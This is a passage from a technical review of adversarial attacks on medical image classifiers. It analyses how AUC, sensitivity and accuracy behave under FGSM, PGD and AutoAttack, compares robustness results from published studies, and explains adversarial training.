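The larger class is presumably the benign moles. If so, FGSM made the classifier miss 77 of the 82 melanomas it had found (94%) and label as malignant 250 of the 385 benign moles it had classified correctly (65%). The overall success rate of 70% doesn't show this difference. By the limits above, the AUC of the underlying scores under FGSM could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.39. The drop from 78.74% to 20.58% also compares two different sets of images, because the second figure covers only the 467 images the classifier got right, on which it would score 100%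 without an attack.

### When the attacker alters only some images

Researchers usually calculate the AUC under attack as if the attacker had altered every test image. Finlayson and colleagues targeted the wrong answer "in every case". In *RAID*, a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated pictures, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) perturbed all 24,000 images, including the genuine photographs. A dishonest clinic would alter only its own patients' images, and perhaps only a few of those.

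Suppose the attacker alters a random fraction f of images. Pick one ill and one healthy patient at random. The attacker has altered neither image with probability (1 − f)², only the ill patient's with probability f(1 − f), only the healthy patient's with the same probability, and both with probability f². Averaging over these cases gives

AUC(f) = (1 − f)²C + f(1 − f)(M₁ + M₂) + f²D

Here C is the clean AUC and D is the AUC with every image attacked. M₁ compares attacked ill patients with unaltered healthy ones, and M₂ compares unaltered ill patients with attacked healthy ones. Fairness research uses the same kind of decomposition for demographic groups. *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (2019) proves that overall AUC splits into comparisons within and between groups, and *Bipartite Ranking Fairness through a Model Agnostic Ordering Adjustment* (2023) weights each comparison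 by its share of the pairs. The mixed terms, M₁ and M₂, matter because AUC does not simply add up over subsets of the data (*Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, 2025).

For model A and a shift of 0.31, C is 1.00, M₁ and M₂ are each 0.67 (6 of 9 pairs), and D is 0.11 (1 of 9). With f = 10%, the three parts are 0.810, 0.120 and 0.001, which add up to an AUC of 0.931. The last column of the table shows a more realistic classifier, with a clean AUC of 0.90, under the worst possible attack, where M₁, M₂ and D are all 0.

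| Share of images attacked | Model A, shift 0.31 | Clean AUC 0.90, worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 0.900 |
| 1% | 0.993 | 0.882 |
| 10% | 0.931 | 0.729 |
| 100% | 0.111 | 0.000 |

For small f, the loss in AUC is roughly f(2C − M₁ − M₂), so an attack on 1% of images lowers AUC by at most about two points. A hospital monitoring its AUC would probably miss a drop that small, because an AUC of 0.90 measured on 100 ill and 900 healthy patients has a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.04 by Hanley and McNeil's formula for the standard error. The danger to a patient whose image the attacker altered does not depend on f.

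### Attacks on one class, and the clinic's threshold

An attacker with a motive seldom picks patients at random. If the attacker alters a share f₁ of ill patients' images and none of the healthy ones, the formula becomes

AUC = (1 − f₁)C + f₁M₁

If an attack hides cancers by lowering all three of model A's ill scores by 0.12, the lowest becomes 0.48, which is still above the highest healthy score of 0.45, so AUC stays at 1.00. Sensitivity, however, falls from 100% to 67%. If the attack lowers the scores by 0.31, AUC falls to 0.67 and sensitivity to 33%. Specificity stays at 100% in both cases.

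Overall accuracy can also be misleading. *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Hyperspectral Imaging Exploiting Spectral-Spatial Dependencies and Multiscale Features* (2026) describes an attack on classifiers that label each pixel of an image recorded at many wavelengths. The attack sharply reduced accuracy on tumour pixels, but overall accuracy stayed high because most pixels showed no lesion.

An attack that shifts all scores in the same direction can leave AUC unchanged. Halving all of model A's scores preserves their order, so AUC stays at 1.00, but every ill patient now scores below the 0.5 threshold and sensitivity is 0%. A clinic that perturbs all its images towards "ill" to justify more procedures could therefore do a lot of harm with little effect on AUC.

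AUC covers every possible threshold, so it measures performance as if the clinic could choose a new one after the attack. Model B keeps an AUC of 1.00 at a shift of 0.12 because a threshold of 0.30 would still separate its patients perfectly. But the clinic is still using 0.50, and at that threshold the classifier calls two of the three ill patients healthy. Sensitivity under attack at the clinic's threshold is the chance that the classifier still catches an ill patient whose image the attacker altered, and specificity under attack is the chance that it still correctly classifies a healthy one. These two measures matter to an individual patient. AUC is based on comparing two patients, which the clinic never does, but it does indicate whether resetting the threshold could repair the damage.

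### More than two diagnoses

Ma and colleagues give no AUC for their three-class and four-class X-ray tasks because they treat it as a two-class measure. The usual solution is to calculate an AUC for each diagnosis against all the others combined, then average them. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports this "macro-averaged" AUC alongside balanced accuracy (the average of each class's accuracy) and finds similar trends in both.

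With three or more classes, an accuracy of 0% no longer forces AUC to 0. Suppose there is one image of each of three diseases, and after the attack the classifier gives these probabilities:

| True disease | P(disease 1) | P(disease 2) | P(disease 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |

The classifier misdiagnoses all three images. For each disease, though, the image that shows it gets a higher score for that disease than one of the other two images, so all three AUCs and their average are 0.5. An AUC near 0.5 may therefore result from an attack that succeeded on every image.

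Averages also hide the classes that suffered most. In Béthune and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, the average guaranteed AUC at the largest perturbation was 57.5%, which looks slightly better than guessing. The guarantee was 96.2% for the digits 0 and 1 but only 14.1% for the digit 2, and no digit had a guarantee between 27% and 68%.

In a multi-label task, the classifier gives each finding its own probability because one image can show several. If a chest X-ray model covers 14 findings with an AUC of 0.80 each, an attack that reduces one of them to 0 lowers the average only to 0.74. The type of error also matters. In one example from *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026), FGSM and PGD changed a diagnosis of effusion (fluid around the lung) to "No Finding", while an attack that used an image generator changed it to emphysema. Only the change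 to "No Finding" could send the patient home untreated. Reporting AUC, sensitivity and specificity under attack for each finding shows which findings the attack affects and whether it causes missed diagnoses or false ones.

### Training for AUC and attacking it

Cross-entropy treats each image separately, so common diagnoses dominate it when a disease is rare. An alternative is to train on pairs, with a loss such as

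(1 − (score of ill − score of healthy))²

averaged over all pairs of one ill and one healthy patient. Hou, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *AdAUC*, combined this loss with adversarial training. Each ill patient's term involves every healthy patient, which makes the calculation slow. Hou and colleagues use an equivalent form with three extra variables, two of which track the average scores of the two classes. The loss then splits into one term per image. Training alternates between PGD attacks on the images and updates to the network, and the attacks grow stronger as training proceeds.

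They tested the method on everyday photographs and handwritten digits, with about one positive image for every nine negative ones. These are the AUCs for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, where both adversarially trained models used the gradually strengthened attacks:

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.726 | 0.404 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
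| Cross-entropy, adversarial | 0.683 | 0.630 | 0.432 | 0.438 |
| AUC loss | 0.789 | 0.661 | 0.006 | 0.074 |
| AUC loss, adversarial | 0.753 | 0.695 | 0.528 | 0.529 |

Without adversarial training, the model trained with the AUC loss looks fairly robust to FGSM, but 20 steps of PGD reduce its AUC almost to zero. Reporting AUC under FGSM alone would therefore have been badly misleading. Adversarial training with the AUC loss gave the highest AUC under every attack in the table.

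AutoAttack is normally a stronger test than 20-step PGD, but it left a higher AUC in 17 of the 18 models that Hou and colleagues trained across three datasets. This is probably because AutoAttack stops perturbing an image once the classifier gets it wrong, rather than pushing the score further past the threshold. An attack designed to reduce accuracy can therefore understate the possible damage to AUC.

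Hou and colleagues motivate their method with an example in which an attack lowers accuracy from 0.8 to 0.6 but raises AUC from 0.714 to 0.762. An attack that lowered every positive case's score and raised every negative case's score could not increase AUC, because it would not improve the ordering of any positive-negative pair. Some scores must therefore have moved in the correct direction, which can happen when the attacker uses the model's own predictions instead of the true labels.

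A short calculation suggests that an FGSM attack on AUC does not require a scan of the whole dataset when a two-class model gives a single score between 0 and 1. Hou and colleagues argue that the scan is needed because every image is paired with many others. However, cross-entropy and the pairwise loss both rise when an ill patient's score falls and when a healthy patient's score rises. Their gradients with respect to an image therefore differ in size but have the same sign at every pixel. Because FGSM uses only the sign, it produces the same altered image from either loss, as does PGD from the same starting point. The advantage of AUC training must then come mainly from how training on the attacked images changes the network's parameters. This is consistent with Hou and colleagues' explanation that the advantage comes from a decision boundary that lies further from the rare positive examples.

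In *Revisiting AUC-Oriented Adversarial Training With Loss-Agnostic Perturbations*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2023) object that AdAUC unrealistically assumes attackers know the victim model was trained with an AUC loss. The same calculation weakens this objection, because that knowledge makes little difference to gradient-sign attacks on a two-class model.

FGSM limits the change to every image equally, whereas an attacker with a total budget to share among images can concentrate it on a few. Dai, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *DRAUC*, give the example of one positive case with a score of 0.99 and 99 negative cases at 0.01. Moving them all to 0.0198 destroys the ranking. The average squared change is only 0.0095 by their formula (they print 0.0097), and nearly all of it comes from the positive case. Training against such an attacker would mean learning from a positive example that now looks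 negative, so Dai and colleagues give each class its own budget.

AUC can understate the damage from an attack when a disease is rare. Suppose one ill patient ranks above 99 healthy ones, and an attack moves one healthy patient to the top. AUC falls only from 1.00 to 0.99, but average precision, which reflects how many of the highest-ranked patients are ill, falls from 1.00 to 0.50. Li, Tong and Yang train for adversarially robust average precision for this reason, arguing that robustness measured by average accuracy is not enough. In medical imaging, *Comprehensive language-image pre-training for 3D medical image understanding* (2025) uses the closely related area under the precision-recall curve to choose its classifiers, because many abnormalities are rare.

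Recent work has tended to study AUC training and adversarial training separately. *Pairwise AUC Optimization Needs Corrective Power* (2026) studies pairwise losses and includes a test that separates severe from moderate disease in retinal photographs, but it does not test attacks. *TAET* (2025) and Zhao, Min and colleagues' *Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training* (2026) use adversarial training on imbalanced data, but they aim for robustness across classes instead of AUC. Zhao and colleagues periodically measure which classes the attacked model confuses, then strengthen training at the boundaries between them. In a two-class task, robust accuracy averaged over the classes equals the yes-or-no AUC that Ma and colleagues report, so a model could score well on this average at one threshold and still rank patients poorly.

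## Attacks on conventionally trained medical classifiers

A conventionally trained classifier is trained only on unaltered images and their correct labels, with no defence against attack. Researchers have run white-box attacks on such medical classifiers since 2018, and strong attacks have usually brought accuracy close to zero. FGSM often reduces accuracy much less than PGD at the same perturbation budget, so an FGSM result alone can make a classifier look safer than it is.

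### The first experiments

Finlayson and colleagues published one of the earliest experiments in 2018. Their classifiers are now dated, but later teams copied the design. They retrained three copies of ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, on public medical images: one to detect diabetic retinopathy serious enough for referral, one to detect pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) on X-rays, and one to separate melanomas from benign moles. They attacked each classifier with 20 steps of PGD at ε = 0.02. They don't give the pixel scale. The largest change to a pixel was about 5 grey levels if pixels ran from 0 to 1, or 2.5 if they ran from −1 to 1.

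On unaltered images, the three classifiers had accuracies of 91.0%, 94.9% and 87.6%, and AUCs of 0.910, 0.937 and 0.858. Under PGD attack, all three had an accuracy of 0% and an AUC of 0.000, while their average confidence rose from between 90% and 96% to 100.0%. Confidence rose because PGD keeps raising the loss after the diagnosis has changed, which pushes the probability of the wrong diagnosis towards one. A clinic that sent only low-confidence cases to a doctor would therefore have caught almost none of these errors.

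The same team also tried adversarial patches, which are visible stickers rather than faint changes. A single patch, optimised over the whole training set, works on images the attacker has never seen. White-box patches left accuracy at 0.3% or less on all three tasks. Control patches of ordinary images left it at 67.5% or more, so covering part of the picture doesn't explain the failure.

In 2019, Ma and colleagues used the same three tasks and network with a much smaller budget of half a grey level (ε = 1/255). They compared FGSM with three attacks that take 20 or 40 steps: PGD, the basic iterative method (PGD without its random starting point), and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which lowers the network's score for the correct diagnosis relative to its highest score for a wrong one.

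| Attack, ε = 1/255 | Accuracy, retina | Accuracy, chest X-ray | Accuracy, skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.03% | 93.99% | 87.62% |
| FGSM | 1.15% | 1.90% | 29.98% |
| Basic iterative method | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.21% |
| PGD | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.43% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.04% | 0.00% | 0.21% |

At ε = 1/255, FGSM looks almost as strong as the other attacks on retinal images and chest X-rays, but only because that perturbation budget is more than enough to fool both classifiers. At ε = 0.3/255, FGSM reduced the chest classifier's accuracy to 16.26%, while PGD reduced it to 0.56%. On skin images, the gap was already large at 1/255.

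### A chest classifier with 94% accuracy

Ma and colleagues' chest classifier had an accuracy of 93.99% on unaltered X-rays but an AUC of 61.25%. Finlayson and colleagues trained the same network to detect the same condition on X-rays from the same public collection, and reported an accuracy of 94.9% and an AUC of 93.7%. The most likely reason for the difference is that Ma and colleagues calculated AUC as the average of sensitivity and specificity, as they did for their skin classifier.

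If so, sensitivity and specificity add up to 122.5%. With an accuracy of 93.99%, one of them must be at least 94.0% and the other between 22.5% and 28.5%. The low one is presumably sensitivity, because pneumothorax is rare. That would mean the classifier missed roughly three out of four patients with the condition before any attack. By the same arithmetic, at most 7.8% of the test images showed pneumothorax, so labelling every X-ray healthy would have given an accuracy of at least 92.2%.

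Class imbalance also affects what the success rate measures. At least 98% of the X-rays that the classifier got right were healthy, so FGSM's success rate of about 98% on this task is almost entirely a rate of false alarms. The effect on ill patients shows up only in the AUC under attack, which was 0.96%, almost exactly half the accuracy of 1.90%. That can happen only if accuracy is about 1.9% on one class and 0% on the other. FGSM therefore made the classifier miss every pneumothorax it had found, and the few X-rays it still classified correctly were all healthy.

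Finlayson and colleagues' much higher AUC suggests that the network may rank patients well even when it misses most of the ill ones at a 50% threshold. A lower threshold might have detected many of them in unaltered images, but it would not have helped against PGD, which made the network misclassify every X-ray in both classes.

### Large networks and sharp loss surfaces

Ma and colleagues offer two explanations for why a perturbation of half a grey level is enough to fool these classifiers. The first is that medical images are full of biological texture, so much of the image influences the output, including parts unrelated to the disease. The second, which they consider more important, is that networks designed for a thousand kinds of everyday object are too complex for a simple medical task. This gives them a sharp loss surface, meaning that the loss rises steeply with small changes to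 the image.

Their evidence is mostly visual. They plotted how the loss changed as they perturbed individual images in two adversarial directions, by up to 8/255 in each. The loss rose steeply around medical images but stayed nearly flat around natural photographs. They did not train a smaller network on the same medical task, which would have tested the explanation directly.

Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022) ran that test in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*. They trained a plain network with five convolution layers, and ResNets with 8, 20, 32 and 50 layers, from random starting values. The images were chest X-rays with and without pneumonia, skin lesions, and optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans of the retina in cross-section. They trained each network ten times on different splits of the data. All five networks were between 95% and 98%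 accurate on unaltered images. The paper uses ε values up to 10 on images scaled from 0 to 1, so the unit must be grey levels.

| Network | Chest, ε = 1: FGSM | PGD | Skin, ε = 0.1: FGSM | PGD | OCT, ε = 2: FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-layer | 88.8% | 88.4% | 92.8% | 92.6% | 88.6% | 78.4% |
| ResNet-8 | 24.6% | 15.1% | 66.3% | 53.3% | 63.9% | 55.9% |
| ResNet-20 | 15.1% | 7.1% | 49.4% | 38.2% | 63.0% | 35.2% |
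| ResNet-32 | 5.8% | 0.4% | 53.2% | 41.8% | 67.9% | 38.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 9.4% | 0.8% | 49.1% | 43.6% | 68.7% | 36.1% |

The five-layer network was far more robust than any ResNet, and Rodriguez and colleagues advise hospitals without the means to defend a model to choose the smallest one that performs adequately. The ResNets fit the explanation less well. ResNet-8 was the most robust ResNet under PGD on all three tasks, but beyond 20 layers there is no consistent order, and on OCT scans under FGSM the 50-layer network did best. Many of these differences are smaller than the variation between training runs, whose standard deviation was often about 10 points. The table also exaggerates the differences between networks, because Rodriguez and colleagues picked, for each kind of image, the ε at which the most and least robust networks differed most.

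The winning five-layer network is shallow, but it may not be the smallest. Its filters cover 7 × 7 pixels and its layers widen from 32 channels to 512, which comes to about 8.5 million weights, while ResNet-20 and ResNet-32 in their standard forms have fewer than half a million each. It also has larger filters than the ResNets and lacks their shortcut connections. The experiment can't separate the effects of these differences, so it supports choosing a simple design but doesn't prove that an excess of weights causes the vulnerability.

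For all four ResNets, the reported accuracies on unaltered OCT scans match those on unaltered skin images to two decimals, although the standard deviations differ. One set is probably a copying error, so the claim that the networks performed equally well before the attack is less certain for one of the two tasks.

Ma and colleagues also found that the perturbations shift the network's internal features so far from their usual values that a simple detector can recognise attacked images. A detector using features from one of the last layers separated attacked from unaltered images with an AUC above 98% for every attack and task. Another detector, which estimates how images spread out in feature space, did worse on FGSM than on PGD (64.8% against 92.7% on skin images), probably because FGSM is the weaker attack and moves the features less. However, none of the attacks was designed to avoid detection,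 and Ma and colleagues suggest that attacks aimed at the diseased area could produce features that look normal.

### Why one step falls short

Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, ran several attacks on the same classifiers at four values of the perturbation budget ε, and FGSM weakened as ε grew. One classifier was a ResNet-18 that assigned retinal photographs to four grades of retinopathy. It was trained on only 960 images and was 50.0% accurate on the other 240.

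| ε | Accuracy under FGSM | Under PGD, 20 steps | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 22.1% | 12.5% | 6.7% |
| 2/255 | 13.8% | 4.6% | 2.5% |
| 4/255 | 9.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 8/255 | 20.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Doubling the perturbation budget from 4/255 to 8/255 raised the number of correct diagnoses under FGSM from 22 to 49. The larger budget includes every perturbation allowed by the smaller one, so the increase is a failure of the attack.

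FGSM's single step overshoots because a deep network's loss surface bends along the way. As the pixels change, some of the network's internal units switch on or off, and a pixel change that at first made the correct diagnosis less likely may start to make it more likely.

A network's margin is its score for the correct diagnosis minus its highest score for a wrong one, so the diagnosis is correct while the margin is positive. In a made-up example, the margin starts at 2 and falls by 1.25 for each of the first three grey levels of perturbation along the FGSM direction, then rises by 0.5 for each further level.

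| Grey levels moved | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 2.00 | 0.75 | −0.50 | −1.75 | −1.25 | 0.75 |
| Diagnosis | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | right |

FGSM succeeds with a perturbation budget of 2 or 4 but fails with a budget of 8. When the influence of some pixels changes during the attack, PGD can reverse its changes to those pixels and reduce the margin further.

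With only two classes, the accuracy of Dong, Chen and colleagues' skin classifier levelled off under FGSM but did not rise again. It was 64.9% on unaltered images, 41.5% under FGSM at 1/255 and 34.5% at 8/255. AutoAttack reduced it to 1.6%, although the FGSM results alone suggest that about a third of the images would be classified correctly at any perturbation budget.

Multi-step attacks can also be too weak. On the same skin classifier, 20-step PGD left an accuracy of 12.5% at 4/255 and 12.8% at 8/255, although a thorough attack should lower accuracy further with the larger budget. On the two-class version of the retinal task at 1/255, PGD left an accuracy of 21.3%, while Square Attack, which uses the classifier's outputs but no gradients, left 13.3%. This may be because Dong, Chen and colleagues fixed PGD's step size at 1/255. At a budget of 1/255, each step is as large as the budget,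 so pixels jump between their limits instead of settling on the best value.

Kovalev and Voynov (2019) saw something similar in *Influence of Control Parameters and the Size of Biomedical Image Datasets*. They attacked eight classifiers of X-rays and tissue images, with ε from 0.02 to 0.20, and counted only images the classifier had originally classified correctly. The success rate grew with ε in seven tasks but fell in the eighth, which concerned the shape of the aorta on X-rays. They suggest that with a fixed step setting the attack could "overstep" the wrong class it was heading for.

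FGSM comes close to PGD when the classifier behaves almost linearly within the budget. Rodriguez and colleagues' five-layer network, for example, had 88.8% under FGSM and 88.4% under PGD on chest X-rays. A smaller budget also narrows the gap because the classifier is closer to linear within it. For Dong, Chen and colleagues' skin classifier, the two attacks differed by 3 points at 1/255 and by 22 points at 8/255. The attacks also agree when a classifier is so fragile that even FGSM fools it on almost every image, as with Ma and colleagues' retinal classifier. In that case, the agreement does not indicate how linear the network is.

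PGD and AutoAttack run quickly enough that computing time is a poor reason to test only with FGSM. In Dong, Chen and colleagues' attacks on the retinal images, FGSM took 0.6 seconds, PGD took 22.6 seconds and AutoAttack took a little over 12 minutes.

### Confident predictions

Kovalev and Voynov also sorted images by the classifier's confidence before the attack. The success rate fell sharply once confidence exceeded 0.95, most clearly for ovarian tumour tissue. If this held generally, hospitals could treat confident diagnoses as less vulnerable to attack.

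In a two-class classifier that turns a score s into a probability p with the logistic function, the attacker has to shift s by ln(p / (1 − p)) to reach the 50% threshold. That shift is larger for confident predictions, so the attacker needs a larger ε to change them if the gradient with respect to the pixels is about the same.

However, part of the effect could come from the attack itself. Kovalev and Voynov's printed formula moves each pixel in proportion to the gradient instead of using only the gradient's sign. If they differentiated the predicted probability p, as their notation suggests, the gradient contains the factor p(1 − p), which shrinks towards zero as p approaches one.

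| Confidence before the attack | Shift in s needed | Factor p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.1 | 0.188 |
| 0.95 | 2.9 | 0.048 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.010 |

An image with a confidence of 0.99 needs about four times the shift of an image at 0.75, but an attack whose steps scale with the gradient starts with steps about 19 times smaller. FGSM and sign-based PGD avoid this problem because they use only the gradient's sign. They fail only if the computer rounds the gradient to exactly zero, which is a form of gradient masking. High confidence therefore gives little protection against a well-built attack. In Finlayson and colleagues' experiment, the average confidence on unaltered chest X-rays was 96.1%, and PGD still fooled the classifier on every image.

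Kovalev and Voynov also retrained a breast-cancer classifier on larger and larger sets of tissue images and attacked each version. They found no relationship between the attacks' success rate and the amount of training data, though they had expected one.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer experiments cover more kinds of network, and some report much smaller losses. In *Brain Tumor Classifiers Under Attack*, Deem, Goodman and colleagues (2026) tested three families of network that sort MRI scans into three types of brain tumour: BrainNet, built on ResNet; BrainNeXt, built on ResNeXt, which runs many small filters side by side; and a ResNet with dilated filters, which skip pixels to cover a wider area. They trained each on full-size scans of 512 × 512 pixels and on scans reduced to 160 × 160, and left out the usual random flips and rotations in one of the reduced versions.

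The perturbation budgets ranged from 0.02 to 0.05 on a 0 to 1 scale. At 0.03, nearly 8 grey levels, white-box FGSM lowered the accuracy of the largest BrainNeXt by about 22% on full-size scans. The lowest white-box accuracy at that budget was about 63%, for a dilated network trained on small scans without flips or rotations. Ma and colleagues' classifiers failed almost completely at a fifteenth of this budget.

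The step size may explain much of the difference, because an FGSM step of 8 grey levels can easily overshoot. Comparison with transfer attacks also suggests that the white-box attacks were weak. On small scans with flips and rotations, FGSM images computed on BrainNet cut the dilated network's accuracy by about 32%, while images computed on the dilated network itself, or on two near-copies of it, cut its accuracy by 23% to 35%. An attacker who has the network's parameters can use any image that a transfer attacker can, so a thorough white-box attack ought to do clearly better.

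The evidence doesn't show that these newer networks are robust, and Deem and colleagues' PGD attacks probably don't settle the question either. One version took 10 steps, each a tenth of the perturbation budget, so a pixel that began at its original value could reach its limit only if the gradient kept the same sign throughout. Attacks with more and larger steps lowered accuracy the most, to 58.36% for BrainNet in a transfer attack.

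In their comparison of image sizes, the small scans were more vulnerable, although Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' theory predicts that larger inputs are easier to attack. That theory concerns small changes, for which the first-order approximation holds, and a change of 8 grey levels may be well outside that range. Deem and colleagues suggest instead that shrinking removes fine spatial detail that a network needs to learn robustly.

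Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero (2026), in *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging*, tested four small networks, each with fewer than a million weights. One was their own design, ZACH-ViT, a vision transformer that ignores the order of the image patches. They trained the networks on only 50 images per class from each of seven datasets in MedMNIST, a collection of standardised medical images. Each score under attack is an average over perturbation budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8/255. The scores are AUC for two-class tasks and macro-F1 for the others. Macro-F1 combines missed and false diagnoses for each class, then averages over the classes.

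ZACH-ViT kept 23% of its clean performance under FGSM and 18% under 10-step PGD. ABMIL kept the most of any network, 31% and 30%. On chest X-rays of pneumonia, ZACH-ViT's AUC fell from 0.813 to 0.282 under FGSM and 0.231 under PGD. Networks far smaller than ResNet-50 are therefore fragile too, which counts against size alone as the explanation. The experiment does not rule out that a million weights are still too many for a few hundred training images.

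The ranking of the four networks also depended on the attack. Averaged over the seven sets, ABMIL came last under FGSM but first under PGD, the stronger attack, so a developer who compared designs by FGSM alone would have rejected it. Its scores were nearly the same under both attacks, while the transformers' scores fell further under PGD, which takes several steps. Many of these scores differ by only a few hundredths and vary as much between training runs, so neither ranking is firm.

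Results on foundation models, the large pretrained models that developers adapt to many tasks, come mostly from PGD attacks. *SafeMed-R1* (2025) tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on eight kinds of medical image from CT to microscopy. Models with standard fine-tuning did well on unaltered images, but their overall accuracy dropped to about 25% or 26% under PGD. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) describes a single faint noise pattern that disrupts the features of several pathology models, including some not used to design it. Large-scale pretraining has not removed the weakness that Finlayson and colleagues found in 2018.

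### Are medical images easier to attack than photographs?

Ma and colleagues say medical image classifiers are more vulnerable to adversarial attacks than classifiers of photographs, and later papers, including those by Rodriguez and colleagues and by Dong, Chen and colleagues, repeat the claim. It rests on the perturbation budget ε that attacks needed. Multi-step attacks on the medical classifiers succeeded on nearly every image with ε below 1/255, while attacks on photographs often needed more than 8/255.

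The two perturbation budgets aren't directly comparable because they come from different tasks. The medical attacks were untargeted, while the figure for photographs comes from targeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers, which choose among a thousand classes. Forcing one particular wrong answer out of so many is much harder than causing any error. Adjusting for pixel scale doesn't remove this problem, though it may favour Ma and colleagues' argument. Their 1/255 is only half a grey level, so the gap between the budgets is even wider if the photographs used a 0 to 1 scale.

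Their finding that accuracy under FGSM falls as the number of classes grows also weakens the claim. At ε = 0.3/255, accuracy was 16.26% on the two-class chest task, 10.07% with three classes and 3.01% with four. Dong, Chen and colleagues found the same pattern on retinal and skin images. Each extra class helps an untargeted attacker by adding a wrong answer whose decision boundary may be close to the image. By that logic, an untargeted attack on a thousand-class photograph classifier should be easy.

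A fairer test applies the same attack to the same model on both kinds of image. *Self-Calibrated Consistency can Fight Back for Adversarial Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports such results for CLIP, a general model that classifies an image by matching it to short text descriptions, under 10-step PGD with ε = 1/255. The success rates below assume that the attack never turned a wrong answer into a right one.

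| Images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lymph-node tissue (PCAM) | 52.02% | 0.08% | 99.8% |
| Aircraft models (FGVC-Aircraft) | 20.10% | 0.00% | 100% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 85.12% | 0.74% | 99.1% |
| ImageNet photographs | 59.69% | 1.15% | 98.1% |
| Larger photographs (STL-10) | 96.40% | 11.00% | 88.6% |
| Everyday objects (Caltech-101) | 85.66% | 14.67% | 82.9% |

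Classifiers of photographs also fail at this perturbation budget, and the medical dataset, PCAM, is at the vulnerable end of a range that includes several photograph datasets. The PCAM model is also a poor representative of medical classifiers. The dataset has two classes, tumour and no tumour, so the model's 52% accuracy before the attack was barely better than guessing. The attack turned guesses into wrong answers, so its 99.8% success rate is weak evidence of how vulnerable a model that can recognise cancer would be.

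A convincing comparison of medical and photograph classifiers would use the same kind of network, trained equally well on both kinds of image, with the same number of classes, input size and attacker's goal, and with perturbation budgets given in grey levels. None of these experiments meets all those conditions. Ma and colleagues' loss surfaces suggest that medical classifiers are more vulnerable, but they cover only a handful of images. Undefended medical classifiers do fail at very small budgets, but it is unproven that they fail at smaller budgets than comparable photograph classifiers.

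Finlayson and colleagues argue that medicine is unusually exposed to adversarial attacks for practical reasons that don't depend on how small ε can be. Hospitals take images in standard positions with standard exposures, so a perturbation need not survive changes of angle and lighting, as one on a road sign must to fool a self-driving car. Most medical classifiers start from one of a few public networks, so attackers can easily build substitute models. Specialists often disagree about borderline cases, so a reviewer may not notice that an attacker has changed the result of one. Hospital software also changes slowly. In 2013 most American hospitals still used a disease-coding scheme from 1978, and a known weakness in a classifier could persist in the same way. They suggest that scanners store a digital fingerprint of every image at capture, which would reveal later changes to the file.

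Pixel budgets may not be the right test for medical images. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* argues that FGSM, PGD and similar attacks may not represent plausible variation between radiographs, and recommends adding attacks that generate realistic images. Ma and colleagues' maps of the image regions behind each decision support this concern. After an attack on a medical image, the influential region moved from the lesion to areas with no bearing on the diagnosis, whereas in an attacked photograph of a cat it moved only from the ear to the face.

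## How adversarial training works and why one-step training can fail

Adversarial training perturbs each batch of images to attack the current network, then adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the loss on the perturbed images. Training against FGSM takes little compute, but the resulting classifier can resist FGSM and still fail against stronger attacks.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the training images. Mądry and colleagues replace each image's loss with the highest loss that any perturbation within the budget could cause:

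min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with |δᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, x for an image and y for its correct diagnosis. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is the training. If the highest cross-entropy loss that any allowed perturbation of an image can cause is below 0.69 (−log 0.5), the network gives the correct diagnosis a probability above 50% under every such perturbation, including those no known attack would find.

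Computing the exact maximum is NP-hard, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) note in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, so in practice training uses an approximate attack. Mądry and colleagues tested PGD by starting it at 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses for each image clustered tightly, with no outliers, which suggests that PGD approximates the maximum well, although it doesn't rule out an isolated point with a much higher loss.

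In the outer step, the algorithm treats the perturbed image as fixed and trains on it as usual. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for a deep network, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss under attack still fell steadily.

### One training step, with FGSM and with PGD

Each FGSM training step takes two backward passes. The first computes the attack, and the second computes the parameter gradient at the perturbed image, which the algorithm uses to update the network.

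PGD training replaces FGSM's single attack step with K smaller ones, each with its own backward pass. One update needs K + 1 gradient computations, compared with two for FGSM training and one for ordinary training. "Free" adversarial training computes the gradients for the perturbation and the weights in one backward pass, and reuses each batch several times so that the perturbation builds up across updates. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, timed PGD, FGSM and "free" training on CIFAR-10.

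| Training | Gradient computations per update | Seconds per pass through the data |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 1 | 13.1 |
| FGSM | 2 | 25.4 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 8 | 104.9 |

The time per gradient computation is about 13 seconds in each row, so the count predicts the cost well.

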